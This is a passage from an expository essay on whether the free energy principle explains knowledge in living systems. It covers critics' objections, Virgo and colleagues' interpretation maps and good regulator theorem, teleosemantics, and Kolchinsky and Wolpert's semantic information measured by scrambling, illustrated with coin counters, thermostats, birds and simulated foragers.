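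Critics also argue that active inference presupposes successful perception and action instead of explaining them. For example, a model based on active inference can describe a bacterium that swims towards sugar as expecting to be near sugar and acting to fulfil that expectation. If the expectation comes from the steady state, it reflects where bacteria of this kind usually are. But they are usually near sugar because they are already good at finding it. To learn how they find it, a biologist has to study the receptors that detect sugar and the motors that turn the cell's tail. A defender could reasonably say that evolution supplied the expectation, but then the explanation comes from evolution and the receptors.

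Ramstead (2022), in *One person's modus ponens*, accepts the description of the trick but denies that the trick is a fault. In his reconstruction, the critics' main argument is that the principle describes only systems with a Markov blanket, that some interesting systems have none, and that the principle therefore doesn't describe those systems. Ramstead grants that the argument is valid but rejects the premise that some interesting systems have no blanket. He cites Sakthivadivel's work on weak blankets as proof that essentially all systems come to have one, in a relaxed sense, as their number of variables grows.

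Ramstead overstates what that work established, since it concerned only sparsely coupled systems, and even sparse coupling does not guarantee a blanket. His reply also requires a blanket to be sufficient for the principle to apply, whereas the critics' first premise makes it only *necessary*. A blanket is not sufficient, because a system can have one without having a synchronisation map.

Even if he is right, the reply answers the objection that the principle leaves out interesting systems by conceding another, that it leaves out nothing. If nearly every large system has a blanket, we learn little from finding one around a bacterium except that the bacterium has many parts. Ramstead would not mind this. He says that being a physical thing means being separable from one's surroundings, and that a blanket expresses this separateness. On that view the principle is meant to apply to everything,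 but "inferring its surroundings" becomes part of the definition of a thing and is no longer something we can learn about bacteria.

Ramstead suggests reading "internal" and "external" as "tracking" and "tracked". This usefully explains how the state of the stomach can be external from the brain's point of view. However, the mathematics often works equally well in both directions. In the chain of three beads, an observer can swap the two ends and say that the outer bead's average position encodes a belief about the inner one. But a barometer tracks the weather and not the reverse, so something other than the mathematics has to determine which side does the tracking.

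He also argues that a model based on the principle is the best available model of a system because it is equivalent to a *maximum entropy* model, which fits what the modeller knows and adds as few assumptions as possible. If a gambler knows only that a die's average roll is 3.5, the maximum entropy model gives each face a probability of one in six. But a crooked die that lands only on 1 and 6, equally often, also averages 3.5. The model is the best one given the gambler's information, and a gambler who had watched the die would have a better one. Similarly, the beliefs that a model based on the principle attributes to a system partly reflect how much the scientist knows, which makes it harder to claim that they are the system's own.

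### What follows from a universal principle

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, compares the free energy principle with Hamiltonian mechanics, a general way of writing the laws of motion in terms of energy. A physicist would reject the claim that stars burn hydrogen *as a consequence of* Hamiltonian mechanics, because Hamiltonian mechanics applies just as well to a cold moon. Byrnes objects in the same way to the claim that an agent learns a model of its environment in order to minimise free energy, since the agent may or may not learn one. He imagines a simple organism that evolved in perfectly uniform surroundings. It would have no use for machinery for learning about them, but it would stay alive and the principle would apply to it.

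The comparison also shows that a principle can apply to everything and still be useful. Hamiltonian mechanics applies to everything, and physicists rely on it to find which quantities stay constant in a system. Much of quantum mechanics also depends on it. Byrnes objects to the free energy principle because he has not found any concrete claim about how the brain works that is easier to see with it than without it.

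Roman Leventov answers Byrnes section by section in *A reply to Byrnes on the Free Energy Principle*. He says the Pong experiment is hard to explain without the principle, but this is a weak example because reinforcement could also explain the result. His broader argument is that a framework is valuable because it is general. Researchers who want to discuss the safety of AI systems whose design nobody yet knows need a vocabulary that doesn't assume a particular design, and he thinks the free energy principle provides one of the very few that start from physics.

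Byrnes and Leventov also disagree about how to describe a lizard that moves to a warm spot when it is cold and to a cool one when it is hot. Byrnes would say it learns from reward, with a comfortable temperature as the reward. He finds it merely confusing to say that the lizard predicts a constant body temperature and acts to make the prediction true. Leventov rightly replies that neither description is the default, and that scientists should find out which predicts the lizard's behaviour better. He then prefers active inference because it is more general and includes a standard form of reward learning as a special case. But if active inference can fit everything that reward learning fits, the lizard's ordinary behaviour can't favour it. Only behaviour that active inference predicts and reward learning doesn't would be evidence for it.

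Leventov concedes that in the path-based version of the principle, a system's beliefs cover only the same period as its own trajectory. An agent that plans also needs beliefs about the future and preferences among possible outcomes. Active inference provides these by having the agent choose the plan with the lowest *expected free energy*, a score that is lower for plans expected to reach preferred outcomes and reduce uncertainty. Leventov is not convinced by how Friston and his colleagues get from the principle to this rule. He suggests treating active inference as a theory inspired by the principle, with added assumptions about where preferences come from and why a system would act on them.

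This weakens the most common reply to the complaint about testing. Defenders say that the principle is a tool for building models, and that what can be tested are process theories, such as the one that Isomura and colleagues tested on cultured neurons. This position is reasonable and describes well how scientists use the principle. But if the process theories do not follow from the principle, their successes are not evidence for it.

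### Particles that infer their own actions

Friston, Da Costa and colleagues offered something closer to a criterion in their 2023 paper on paths. They call a blanket together with what is inside it a "particle", and they sort particles into kinds. A particle is *conservative* if random fluctuations do not disturb its internal and active states, and *dissipative* if they do. It is *active* if it has active states and *inert* if it has none. In a *strange* particle, the active states do not influence the internal states directly, so the particle's actions affect its internal states only through its senses, much as the outside world does. An observer can therefore describe a strange particle as inferring its own actions as well as its surroundings, and they suggest that this kind may be suited to describing sentient behaviour.

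This test does restore a distinction, because a stone with no active states cannot be a strange particle, however long it lasts. But the test is easy to pass. The controller in a room thermostat receives a temperature reading and switches a heater on or off. If nothing reports the switch's position back to the controller, the heater affects the controller only by warming the room. The thermostat then has the wiring of a strange particle, but most people would not conclude that it knows what it is doing.

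An animal's classification can also depend on where the observer draws the boundary. If the active states are the muscles, the animal fits the strange kind, because its brain learns about them through sensors in the muscles and joints. If the active states are the motor neurons in the spinal cord, it doesn't fit, because these neurons send side branches directly back to neighbouring nerve cells. So the classification reflects a system's wiring, relative to a choice of boundary. It doesn't show whether the system has genuine knowledge or is merely coupled to its environment, and persistence plays no part in it.

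### Persisting by rebuilding

Some theorists of life object to something more basic, the principle's idea of persistence. A stone persists because little happens to it, whereas an organism has to keep replacing its own parts, including the parts that do the replacing, or it dies. Di Paolo, Thompson and Beer raised this objection as proponents of *enactivism*, a school that explains the mind through the activity by which a living body maintains itself. In their view, an organism's history keeps changing how it is organised and what it needs, which fits badly with a theory built on a fixed set of states and their long-run probabilities. Kathryn Nave develops the case against the principle at book length in *A Drive to Survive* (2025).

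In *A Matter of Time*, López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026) draw on Nave's argument to point out that pendulums, power grids, candles and organisms may all have a steady-state description. They say one cannot tell from such a description which of these systems produce their own boundaries and the other structures that keep them going.

Two systems can have the same steady-state density even if only one of them has to maintain itself. Suppose that a cell makes an enzyme at a constant average rate, and that each copy lasts an hour on average, so that there are usually about 1,000 copies. Suppose also that a small region of a large tank of dye usually contains about 1,000 dye molecules, as some drift in and others drift out. In both cases the number typically varies by about 32 either way, and the two steady-state densities are the same. But the region doesn't have to make dye molecules or depend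 on them to survive, while the cell has to make about 1,000 new copies of the enzyme every hour. If the cell stops, only about 50 copies will be left after three hours, and if it needs the enzyme to make its other parts, it will die.

A defender can reply that this description leaves out too much, and that adding the cell's protein-making machinery to the list of variables would reveal the difference. It would, but the biologist would recognise it by asking which parts produce which, and the steady-state density doesn't contain that information. Ramstead replies more directly that relaxed blankets allow for the turnover of material, and that most biological processes serve to keep some quantity near a set value, even if the set value itself drifts. The path-based version drops the steady state altogether. These changes answer part of the objection, but the list of variables and the division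 into inside and outside still stay fixed for as long as the path lasts, whereas a growing animal acquires organs that give it new things to sense and new ways to act.

López-Díaz and Gershenson propose to keep blankets and active inference as modelling tools and to base the important distinctions on self-rebuilding. They separate four conditions:

- *Autonomy* is the rebuilding, from within, of the structures that the system depends on.
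- *Goal-directedness* is a tendency to maintain the conditions for staying viable.
- *Agency* requires the system to adjust its dealings with the environment in anticipation of what may happen.
- *Open-endedness* is the ability to change which variables the system measures and controls, and what counts as success for it.

A thermostat has a goal only because somebody set one, whereas a cell's parts have functions because they help to maintain the cell that makes them. Biologists can test for this kind of function by checking what a system produces and what happens when production stops. A stone fails the test. A candle flame is a borderline case, because its heat melts and vaporises the wax that feeds it, but it doesn't make the wax or the wick. Gardner and Baulin similarly reserve the word "agential" for systems that produce and maintain themselves, which they think currently include only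 organisms.

Self-rebuilding is a better mark of life than a steady state is, but a system can rebuild itself without knowing anything about its environment. Byrnes's organism would have to rebuild its membrane and enzymes every day, even though its uniform surroundings would give it nothing to find out. Because an organism has to rebuild itself, some conditions are good for it and others are bad, in a sense that doesn't apply to a stone. It can therefore matter to the organism whether its internal states match the world. This doesn't establish which of those states carry beliefs, or whether they help to keep the organism alive.

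## When a physical state may be read as a belief

An observer who attributes beliefs to a system needs a rule for matching its physical states to beliefs. The free energy principle takes this rule from the statistics of the system and its surroundings. *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (Virgo, Biehl and McGregor, 2021) instead lets the observer propose any rule, called an *interpretation map*, and then test it against how the system's state changes. A map passes if the beliefs it assigns change as Bayes' theorem requires whenever the system receives new information.

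### The consistency condition

Suppose that a device in state *m* receives an input *o* and moves to state *m*′, perhaps partly at random. The observer supplies an interpretation map, which assigns to each state *m* a belief *q*(*x* | *m*) about some hidden fact *x*. The observer also supplies a model, *p*(*o* | *x*), which gives the probability of each input for each possible value of *x*. The reading is consistent if, for every move the device could make,

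*q*(*x* | *m*′) = *q*(*x* | *m*) *p*(*o* | *x*) / *q*(*o* | *m*)

where *q*(*o* | *m*) is the total probability of the input according to the old belief. (If that is zero, Bayes' theorem gives no answer and any new belief will do.)

The right-hand side is the clerk's calculation from the windowless office, and the left-hand side is the belief that the map assigns to the state the device actually ends up in. This version assumes that *x* stays constant, but Virgo and colleagues also give one for hidden states that change.

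An experimenter can check a proposed reading by measuring how the device moves. The condition does not involve the device's real surroundings.

### A device that counts coin flips

One example is a device that counts the heads and tails from tosses of a coin. Its state is the pair of counts, (*h*, *t*). The hidden fact is the coin's bias, *θ*, its chance of landing heads.

Statisticians often describe beliefs about a bias *θ* with a *Beta distribution*. Beta(*a*, *c*) has a density proportional to *θ*^(*a*−1) (1 − *θ*)^(*c*−1) and an average of *a*/(*a* + *c*). If we read the state (*h*, *t*) as the belief Beta(*h*+1, *t*+1), that belief has a density proportional to *θ*^*h* (1 − *θ*)^*t*. If the next flip is heads, Bayes' theorem multiplies this density by *θ*. The device moves to (*h*+1, *t*), and the map assigns the new density to that state. Tails work the same way, so the reading is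 consistent.

Beta(*h*+2, *t*+2) is also consistent. Its density has an extra factor of *θ*(1 − *θ*), from a starting belief that favours fair coins, but each head still multiplies the density by *θ* and adds one to *h*. An observer could even choose Beta(*h*+1000, *t*+1). Under that reading, the device's state after three tails and no heads would represent a 99.6 per cent probability of heads on the next flip.

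Virgo and colleagues also describe a device that stores only the difference between the two counts. An observer can read it as deciding between two coins, one that lands heads 75 per cent of the time and one that lands heads 25 per cent. Each head triples the odds in favour of the first coin and each tail divides them by three. The full counter's two counts determine this difference, so an observer can read the full counter the same way.

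| Flips counted | Chance of heads, from Beta(*h*+1, *t*+1) | Chance of heads, from Beta(*h*+2, *t*+2) | Confidence that it is the 75 per cent coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 3 heads, 1 tail | 0.667 | 0.625 | 0.900 |
| 30 heads, 28 tails | 0.517 | 0.516 | 0.900 |

Before any flips, the figure in the last column is 0.500 because the two coins start out equally likely. After 30 heads and 28 tails, the same physical state can be consistently read either as a belief that the coin is nearly fair or as 90 per cent confidence that it is heavily biased.

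The consistency condition rules out some readings. Beta(2*h*+1, 2*t*+1) fails because it counts every flip twice, multiplying the density by *θ*² after heads where Bayes' theorem requires *θ*. But every device has at least one consistent reading, in which it holds a single unchanging belief about something its inputs give no evidence about. For example, an observer can read a kettle as 70 per cent confident that there is life on Europa, whatever happens to the kettle. Requiring consistency is therefore not enough to answer the objection that the free energy principle makes everything a model.

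Noise makes the condition harder to meet. After any input that the device's belief allows, Bayes' theorem permits only one new belief. If the device could move to any of its states after that input, all those states would have to represent that one belief. Virgo and colleagues conclude that a finite device that can move from any state to any other, whatever the input, has only unchanging beliefs. The random fluctuations in Friston's equations can likewise move an internal state almost anywhere. If the result extends to continuous systems, those internal states could meet only an approximate version of the condition. Virgo and colleagues do not know whether the free energy principle satisfies such a version.

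What a device does with its state can narrow the choice of readings. Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the framework to systems that act, using a standard model of decisions under uncertainty. They require the system's actions to be the best ones given the beliefs and goal that the observer attributes to it. Suppose the counter, at three heads and one tail, accepts a bet on heads that breaks even if the chance of heads is 65 per cent. This is the best choice if it believes Beta(*h*+1, *t*+1), but not if it believes Beta(*h*+2, *t*+2). The observer can still keep the second reading by attributing a different goal, one that gives enough extra weight to gains and losses on lopsided coins, compared with those on fair coins, to make accepting the bet the best choice.

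### Beliefs that can be false

Knowledge differs from mere coupling partly because it could have been mistaken. The framework allows for mistakes because a reading depends only on how the device moves. If the counter is connected to a machine that alternates heads and tails, then after fifty of each it has a consistent belief that the next flip is equally likely to be either, although the next flip is certain. The counter doesn't store the order of the flips, so it will never correct the mistake.

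The free energy principle leaves much less room for error, because it takes both the model and the interpretation map from the true steady-state density. In the exact version, the belief attached to the average internal state is the true posterior. That posterior can still favour a false conclusion on a particular occasion. An organism that is rightly 80 per cent confident of food nearby will find none one time in five, even though no other belief would have suited the evidence better. Noise can also move a momentary internal state away from the average. But the exact derivation excludes a system whose typical beliefs are wrong.

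In the bead example, loosening the outer bead's spring changed the synchronisation map, so the inner bead's typical belief stayed correct although the bead had learned nothing.

The same thing would happen with animals in an unfamiliar environment. Newly hatched sea turtles crawl towards the brightest part of the horizon, which on a dark beach is the sea. On a beach with street lamps, many crawl towards the road, and we would naturally say they mistake the lamps for the sea. But if an observer worked out the probabilities from hatchlings on the lit beach, the internal state that bright light causes would correlate with a road ahead. The observer would then have to read that state as a true belief that there is a road ahead. To call the hatchlings mistaken, the observer has to take the map from the dark beaches where their ancestors hatched, and the present statistics give no reason to choose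 those beaches.

### A good regulator theorem for agents

Friston appealed in 2013 to the good regulator theorem, which Roger Conant and Ross Ashby published in 1970. Despite their paper's title, they showed only that good regulators that are not unnecessarily complex are models of what they regulate. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) proves a result for all good regulators, using interpretation maps in place of Conant and Ashby's notion of a model.

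For example, a heating controller has two states, heating and idle. The room warms by one degree a minute while the controller is heating and cools at the same rate while it is idle. At the end of each minute, the controller reads the temperature. It switches to idle at 22 degrees or above and to heating at 19 degrees or below. The owner wants the room to stay between 16 and 25 degrees.

If the controller starts out heating with the room at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, or idle with the room at 20, 21 or 22, the system will always stay within these six combinations. Virgo and colleagues call a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves a *regulating set*. The observer can interpret each controller state as a belief that the room is at one of the temperatures paired with that state in the set. "Heating" then stands for the belief that the room is at 19, 20 or 21 degrees, and "idle" for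 the belief that it is at 20, 21 or 22.

These beliefs list possibilities without giving them probabilities. For an update to be consistent, the new belief must include everything that could be true given the old belief, the action and the latest reading. Suppose the controller has been heating and now reads 22 degrees. The room must be at 22, and the controller switches to idle. The update is consistent because the belief assigned to idle includes 22, even though it also includes 20 and 21 and so doesn't preserve the exact reading.

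According to the theorem, an agent can keep things acceptable indefinitely, from some starting point, if and only if an observer can attribute to it beliefs that update consistently and always imply that it is meeting its goal. The proof is short because the two conditions are the same one in different terms. If no combination in the regulating set ever leads out of the set, the environment's next state is always among those that the agent's next belief allows.

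The theorem covers only deterministic systems that change in discrete steps, but it doesn't require a Markov blanket or steady state. It also applies to an organism that regulates itself. Virgo and colleagues suggest that the acceptable conditions might be all those in which the system still exists. Anything that could persist indefinitely would then have a model of its environment, in the sense that an observer could attribute one to it. This conclusion is close to Friston's original claim and has a valid proof.

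However, the theorem also applies to a doorstop. A doorstop has only one state, so its belief about the room never changes, no matter how complicated the room is. Virgo and colleagues contrast it with a detective, whose beliefs change in detailed ways as clues come in. They accept that a good regulator's model may be trivial, and they do not yet have a way to measure how trivial it is.

They also stress that the interpretation depends on the observer as much as on the system. The observer decides where the agent ends, what its goal is and which regulating set to use. The choice of regulating set matters even for the heating controller. The largest set pairs heating with every temperature from 16 to 24 degrees and idle with every temperature from 17 to 25, so an observer who chose it would attribute much vaguer beliefs to the same controller. The beliefs can also be false. If somebody leaves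 a window open and the room falls to 12 degrees, the controller will be heating, and its belief about the temperature will be wrong under either set.

Some facts about a physical state do not depend on interpretation. In *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism*, a paper about consciousness, Ma and Kanai (2026) point out that engineers call a transistor's high voltage "1" by convention, but whether that voltage opens a gate does not depend on convention. An experimenter can find out what a state does by changing it. Philosophers disagree over what else is needed to find out what the state is *about*.

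### Content from free energy

Ramstead, Friston and Hipólito (2020), in *Is the free-energy principle a formal theory of semantics?*, look to the free energy principle for grounds to read a physical state as a belief. They start from the philosopher Frances Egan's view that the mathematical function a brain mechanism computes provides the explanation, while a description such as "this neuron represents an edge" is a convenient gloss that scientists add. Ramstead and colleagues think they can use the principle to replace the gloss with a description that follows from the physics.

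Ramstead and colleagues base their argument on *information geometry*, which measures distances between probability distributions. The internal states have one geometry as physical states. They have a second because each average internal state corresponds to a distribution over external states, so moving from one internal state to another also means moving from one belief to another. In the bead example, a shift of 0.5 in the inner bead's average position is also a shift of 0.8 in the belief about the outer bead. Ramstead and colleagues argue that this second geometry gives a system's states meaning without an experimenter's help, and that this holds for all of an organism's internal states, whether or not they are in its brain. Ramstead, Hesp and colleagues (2020) put the idea more boldly in *Neural and phenotypic representation under the free-energy principle*, writing that "to exist is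 to know", in the sense of holding Bayesian beliefs.

Such beliefs are far from what most people mean by knowledge. Ramstead and colleagues accept that these beliefs are neither true nor false, since they only describe how variables vary together. *The inner screen model of consciousness* (2023) likewise says that an internal state represents an external one if and only if the two covary lawfully. But lawful covariation is only coupling. Skin darkens lawfully with exposure to the sun, and few people would say that a tan represents the sun.

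Ramstead and colleagues call misrepresentation an "outstanding issue" and agree that measures of covariation cannot account for it. They suggest that free energy might, because it measures how badly the sensory data fit a hypothesis about their causes. The food example shows why this won't work for individual errors. For an organism that spends 90 per cent of its time near food, a firing sensor justifies 97 per cent confidence that food is near. If the sensor fires when the food is far away, the organism is badly misled, yet its free energy is only 0.301 nats. If the sensor does not fire when food is near, the organism still believes with 69 per cent confidence that food is near, but its free energy is 1.347 nats. Free energy depends on the observation and the belief, not on where the food actually is.

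Persistently high free energy could still indicate that an organism has a poor model, if another model would fit its observations better. But Ramstead and colleagues identify the model with the true steady-state density, and no other model can fit better on average. Elsewhere in the paper, they call the model's external states "fictive", meaning guesses that need not correspond to anything real. That would allow the model to be wrong, but it is hard to reconcile with taking the belief from the actual statistics.

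In *Living models or life modelled?*, van Es (2020) further objects that the models are instruments that scientists use to understand organisms. Ramstead and colleagues reply, in effect, that the organism's own body and habits embody the density. But any system with a steady state embodies a density in this sense, including the beads, so the reply doesn't show that the organism uses the density as a model.

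### Content from a history of selection

The philosopher Ruth Millikan developed *teleosemantics*, the view that what a state represents depends on biological functions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, proponents usually take something's function to be what natural selection, or a similar process, selected it for, so a state's content depends on past selection. A heart has the function of pumping blood because pumping blood helped earlier hearts to be passed on, and it keeps that function even when it fails to pump.

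*Teleosemantics* (2016), a chapter in a book on biology and philosophy, applies the idea to monkeys' calls. When one monkey calls and others respond, the responders' behaviour determines what the call means, because the call is true when their response would help them survive. If they dive under a bush, for example, the call might mean that there is an eagle overhead.

Suppose an eagle is present for only one alarm call in ten. Diving under a bush does a monkey little harm, while being caught is fatal, so selection could easily favour monkeys that call this readily. If we interpret the call using current statistics, it is a belief that there is a 10 per cent chance of an eagle, which is correct every time. On the selection view, the call means "eagle" and is false nine times out of ten. The hatchling turtles are also mistaken on this view, since their response to light evolved because it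 led them to the sea.

Godfrey-Smith (1998), in *Semantics, teleological (teleosemantics)*, counts this ability to explain error as an advantage over other naturalistic theories. He says the theories are controversial because they make the content of an organism's present thoughts depend partly on its history. Philosophers often illustrate the problem with an imaginary case in which lightning strikes a swamp and happens to assemble an exact copy of a living person. The copy would walk, talk and find its way home, but under these theories it would have no beliefs because it has no history of selection. Some defenders accept this conclusion, though it is awkward for anyone who wants to find out what a system knows by examining the system.

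According to PhilPapers' *Teleological accounts of mental content*, the main objection to these accounts is that functions are too indeterminate to fix a definite content. A frog snaps at small dark moving things. In the ponds where frogs evolved, these were usually flies, and flies were food. Selection favoured snapping at things that fit all three descriptions, so history alone doesn't settle whether the frog's visual state means "small dark moving thing", "fly" or "food". How the rest of the frog uses the state may favour "food", since only food would have nourished its ancestors, but proponents disagree about the right answer.

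*The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents within a system that already produces and uses such states, but was not designed to explain how such a system first arose. An explanation of that origin that appealed to states with the right downstream use would presuppose what it was meant to explain.

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor leave open the possibility that a designer's intention or an evolutionary past could favour one consistent reading over another where the device's motion cannot. If an inspector built the coin counter to detect a particular pair of crooked coins, that is a good reason to read it as choosing between them. But selection acts on what a device does, and a counter behaves the same way whether an observer reads its state as Beta(*h*+1, *t*+1) or as Beta(*h*+2, *t*+2), so no history of success could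 have favoured one of these beliefs over the other.

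## Measuring which information a system's survival depends on

An experimenter may be able to test whether a system needs its internal state without settling what that state is about. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, propose disrupting the correlations between a system and its surroundings and checking whether the system then maintains itself less well. They define *semantic information* as the information a system has about its environment that is causally necessary for it to keep existing. Unlike theories that rely on past selection, this definition could apply to a newly made cell as well as to an animal with ancestors.

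### Scrambling the match

The experimenter first chooses a system, an environment and a timescale, and specifies how often each combination of system state and environment state occurs at the start. The experimenter also chooses a *viability function*, which measures how well the system is keeping itself in existence at the end of the timescale. One natural choice is the probability that the system can still maintain itself.

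Kolchinsky and Wolpert mostly use negative entropy instead, so a system scores higher if it keeps to fewer states. They cite an estimate that only about one in 2 to the power of 46 million arrangements of a bacterium's atoms is a living bacterium, so if the atoms could be in almost any arrangement, the bacterium is almost certainly dead. Using entropy avoids having to list the living arrangements, but it is only a rough guide because a system can also keep to a few states in which it is dead.

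The next step is the scrambling. Write *p*(*x*, *y*) for the probability that the system starts in state *x* and the environment in state *y*. Full scrambling replaces this with *p*(*x*)*p*(*y*), which pairs each system with an environment picked at random. Each kind of system and each kind of environment occurs as often as before, but neither now carries any information about the other. The experimenter lets both versions run under the same dynamics and compares them:

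Δ*V* = *V*(actual) − *V*(scrambled)

This difference is the *viability value of information*. Kolchinsky and Wolpert illustrate it with three cases:

- Rocks lie in fields for a year. If someone swaps them between fields, they are no more likely to crumble to dust, so the value is very low.
- Hurricanes move over the Caribbean in summer. If someone could move each one to another patch of warm ocean under cool air, they would be in much the same condition an hour later, so the value is again low.
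- Birds have hidden food in a forest and remember where. If someone moves them to other forests, they can't find food and more of them die within the year, so the value is high.

Scrambling leaves a system in the kind of environment it needs. The relocated hurricane still has warm water beneath it, and the relocated bird still has food hidden somewhere nearby. Both depend on their surroundings, but only the bird depends on having information about them.

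### Meaningful and meaningless bits

Suppose that a bird's food is at one of four sites, each equally likely, and that the bird goes to the site it remembers. It survives the winter with probability 0.9 if it goes to the right site and 0.3 otherwise. An exact memory carries 2 bits of information. (One bit, or 0.693 nats, is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely.)

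The bird survives with probability 0.9 when its memory is intact. When its memory is fully scrambled, it picks the right site one time in four, so its probability of survival is 0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 0.45. The viability value of the memory is the difference, 0.9 − 0.45 = 0.45.

To find out which parts of the memory matter, Kolchinsky and Wolpert also use partial scrambling. The experimenter sorts the environment's states into groups and scrambles only within each group. Formally, a function *φ* assigns each environment state to a group, and the system's state then depends only on the group:

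*p̂*(*x* | *y*) = *p*(*x* | *φ*(*y*))

If sites 1 and 2 form a group, a bird whose food is at site 1 is equally likely to remember site 1 or site 2. John Wentworth describes a lack of information similarly in a comment on *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action*, where a medieval smith who can't tell two kinds of iron apart has to work both the same way.

| What the bird's memory still distinguishes | Information left (bits) | Chance of survival |
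|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0.45 |
| One site from the other three | 0.81 | 0.60 |
| One pair of sites from the other pair | 1 | 0.60 |
| Two single sites and a pair | 1.5 | 0.75 |
| All four sites | 2 | 0.90 |

The *information/viability curve* shows the highest viability any grouping achieves at each amount of remaining information. This bird reaches a viability of 0.9 only with the full 2 bits, so all of its information is meaningful.

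Now suppose the bird also remembers whether an oak across the valley has fallen. The oak is equally likely to have fallen or not, and its state has nothing to do with the food. The memory now holds 3 bits. If the experimenter groups together environments that differ only in the state of the oak, 2 bits remain and the chance of survival is still 0.9. Any further grouping lowers that chance. The *amount of semantic information* is the smallest amount of information that can remain while viability stays the same, which here is 2 of the 3 bits.

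The *semantic content* of a memory state is the distribution of environments given that state after this optimal scrambling. For a bird that remembers "site 3, oak fallen", the content is that the food is certainly at site 3 and the oak is equally likely to be standing or fallen.

Some information is useless because it is more precise than the system needs. Kolchinsky and Wolpert simulated an agent that starts in the middle of a row of five places and knows exactly which one contains food, which amounts to 2.32 bits of information. The agent can eat anything within one place of itself, so if the food is at any of the three middle places, it can eat at once and doesn't need to know which, and therefore only 1.37 of the 2.32 bits are meaningful.

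The amount of semantic information a system has doesn't measure how much that information benefits it. In another of their examples, a hamburger containing a million joules is at one of two places, and the system has time to visit only one. Knowing which place increases the energy the system obtains by half a million joules on average. Acquiring that one bit at room temperature takes at least about 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

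The bird's memory is *stored* semantic information, which a system has at the start. A system acquires *observed* semantic information over time, as when a bacterium keeps measuring the direction of food and swims towards it. Here the relevant quantity is *transfer entropy*, the amount by which knowing the environment's present state reduces uncertainty about the system's next state, given the system's present state. To test for observed information, the experimenter scrambles the environment's influence on the system at every step, but leaves the starting conditions and the system's influence on the environment unchanged.

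### Why a rock does not qualify

Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method counts a correlation between a system and its environment as semantic information only if the system's persistence depends on it. The temperature inside a stone is correlated with the weather, so on the loose reading of the free energy principle it encodes a belief about the weather. Under Kolchinsky and Wolpert's method, the correlation is not semantic information, because the stone would last just as long without it. A stone outlasts any bird, but this doesn't change the result, because the method doesn't measure persistence itself.

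However, with a different choice of starting conditions, some rocks can have semantic information. Suppose half the rocks are granite and lie in acidic streams, and half are limestone and lie in dry fields. All of them will last. If someone pairs rocks and places at random, a quarter of the rocks will be limestone in acid and will dissolve. Scrambling reduces the chance of survival from 1 to 0.75, so by the definition a rock's composition carries 1 bit of semantic information about acidity.

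This case is realistic, because limestone in acidic streams has often dissolved already, and the rocks that are left tend to suit their surroundings. But the limestone did not acquire or use any information. Observed semantic information excludes these rocks, since the granite receives nothing from the stream that affects what it does next. A criterion for knowledge based on persistence therefore needs some requirement about how a system comes to match its environment or what it does with the match, and stored semantic information has neither.

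### Foragers, daisies and cells

In *Semantic information in a model of resource gathering agents* (2023), Sowinski, Carroll-Nellenback and colleagues applied the method to a simulated forager. The forager moves at a constant speed, burns fuel at a constant rate and dies when it runs out. Food appears at random places and later decays. When food comes within the forager's sensor range, *R*, the forager turns and travels straight towards it until the food is within collecting distance, *r*.

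Sowinski and colleagues measured the forager's viability by its expected lifetime. They scrambled its observed information by adding a random error to the direction it sensed. They tried 200 levels of error, from none to a completely random direction, and ran 10,000 simulations at each level.

Over a wide range, losing information barely shortened the forager's expected lifetime. The forager only has to pass within a distance *r* of the food to collect it, so even when the food is at the limit of its sensor's range, *R*, its heading can be off by up to arcsin(*r*/*R*) to either side. If *R* is ten times *r*, the permitted error is 5.7 degrees, and about 5 bits per detection are enough. With larger errors the forager begins to miss, and its expected lifetime drops steeply. Sowinski and colleagues call the point where this drop begins the *semantic threshold*. It depends only on *r*/*R*, and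 it did not change when they varied the forager's speed and search strategy or used median lifetime instead of expected lifetime.

The abundance of food affects whether the forager needs information at all. Above a certain speed, one meal carries it far enough to reach another by chance. Even a forager that moves in random directions can then live more or less indefinitely. Its survival no longer depends on its sensor, though the sensor may work as well as before.

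In a system like this, the threshold also depends on how small a loss of viability the experimenter decides to ignore. Even a tiny error makes the forager's path slightly longer, so its lifetime falls very slightly even where the curve looks flat. The original definition allows no loss of viability, so under a strict reading every bit of a perfect sensor's unlimited precision would count as meaningful.

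*Exo-Daisy World* (Sowinski, Ghoshal and Frank, 2024) applies the same ideas to a simulated planet. Black daisies warm the planet by absorbing sunlight, white daisies cool it by reflecting sunlight, and the star's brightness fluctuates. The system is the two daisy populations, and its environment is the planet's temperature and the star's brightness. Viability is the average share of the habitable area that daisies cover.

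Trying every possible intervention would have taken too much computation, so the researchers left out the scrambling and compared viability with mutual information across simulations. Most results fell into two clusters, one low on both measures and one high on both. Viability rose sharply near 2.5 and 3.5 bits of mutual information, though the exact figures depend on how the researchers grouped the data. The researchers suggest that daisies may need more correlation with their environment to become established than to survive afterwards, but they do not claim to have found a strict semantic threshold.

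They were right to be cautious, because low viability would coincide with low mutual information between daisies and environment even if the daisies had never needed that information to survive. If all the daisies die, their number stays at zero and cannot vary with anything, so the mutual information is also zero.

*Individuality from information and intervention* (2026) proves a related point for cellular automata, which are rows or grids of cells that change according to simple local rules. It first constructs two systems that produce the same record, although two copies of a pattern can affect each other in only one of them. No information measure applied to the record alone can tell these systems apart. Interventions are also insufficient if the experimenter notes only which changes have effects and not how much information gets through, because a pattern that carries its contents forward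 intact can then look the same as one that destroys most of them.

Laboratory work is at an early stage. According to Sowinski and colleagues, the only earlier use of the method was a short study of synthetic cells. In *The Physics of Life*, Bartlett, Eckford and colleagues (2025) describe synthetic cells as a proposed platform for experiments in which researchers would program chemical signals that change what a receiving cell does. They could then scramble a signal and measure what the receiver lost.

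Bartlett and colleagues also describe a proposed experiment with molecules that copy themselves in a flow reactor. The light on the reactor would switch between weak and strong, and each level would favour a different kind of molecule. The mixture left over from one period could act as a memory. If the light in one period helps predict the light in the next, this memory should increase production in proportion to the mutual information between the two periods. The experiment would test whether information helps a very simple chemical system grow, which is close to asking whether it helps such a system survive.

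### Harmful information and false information

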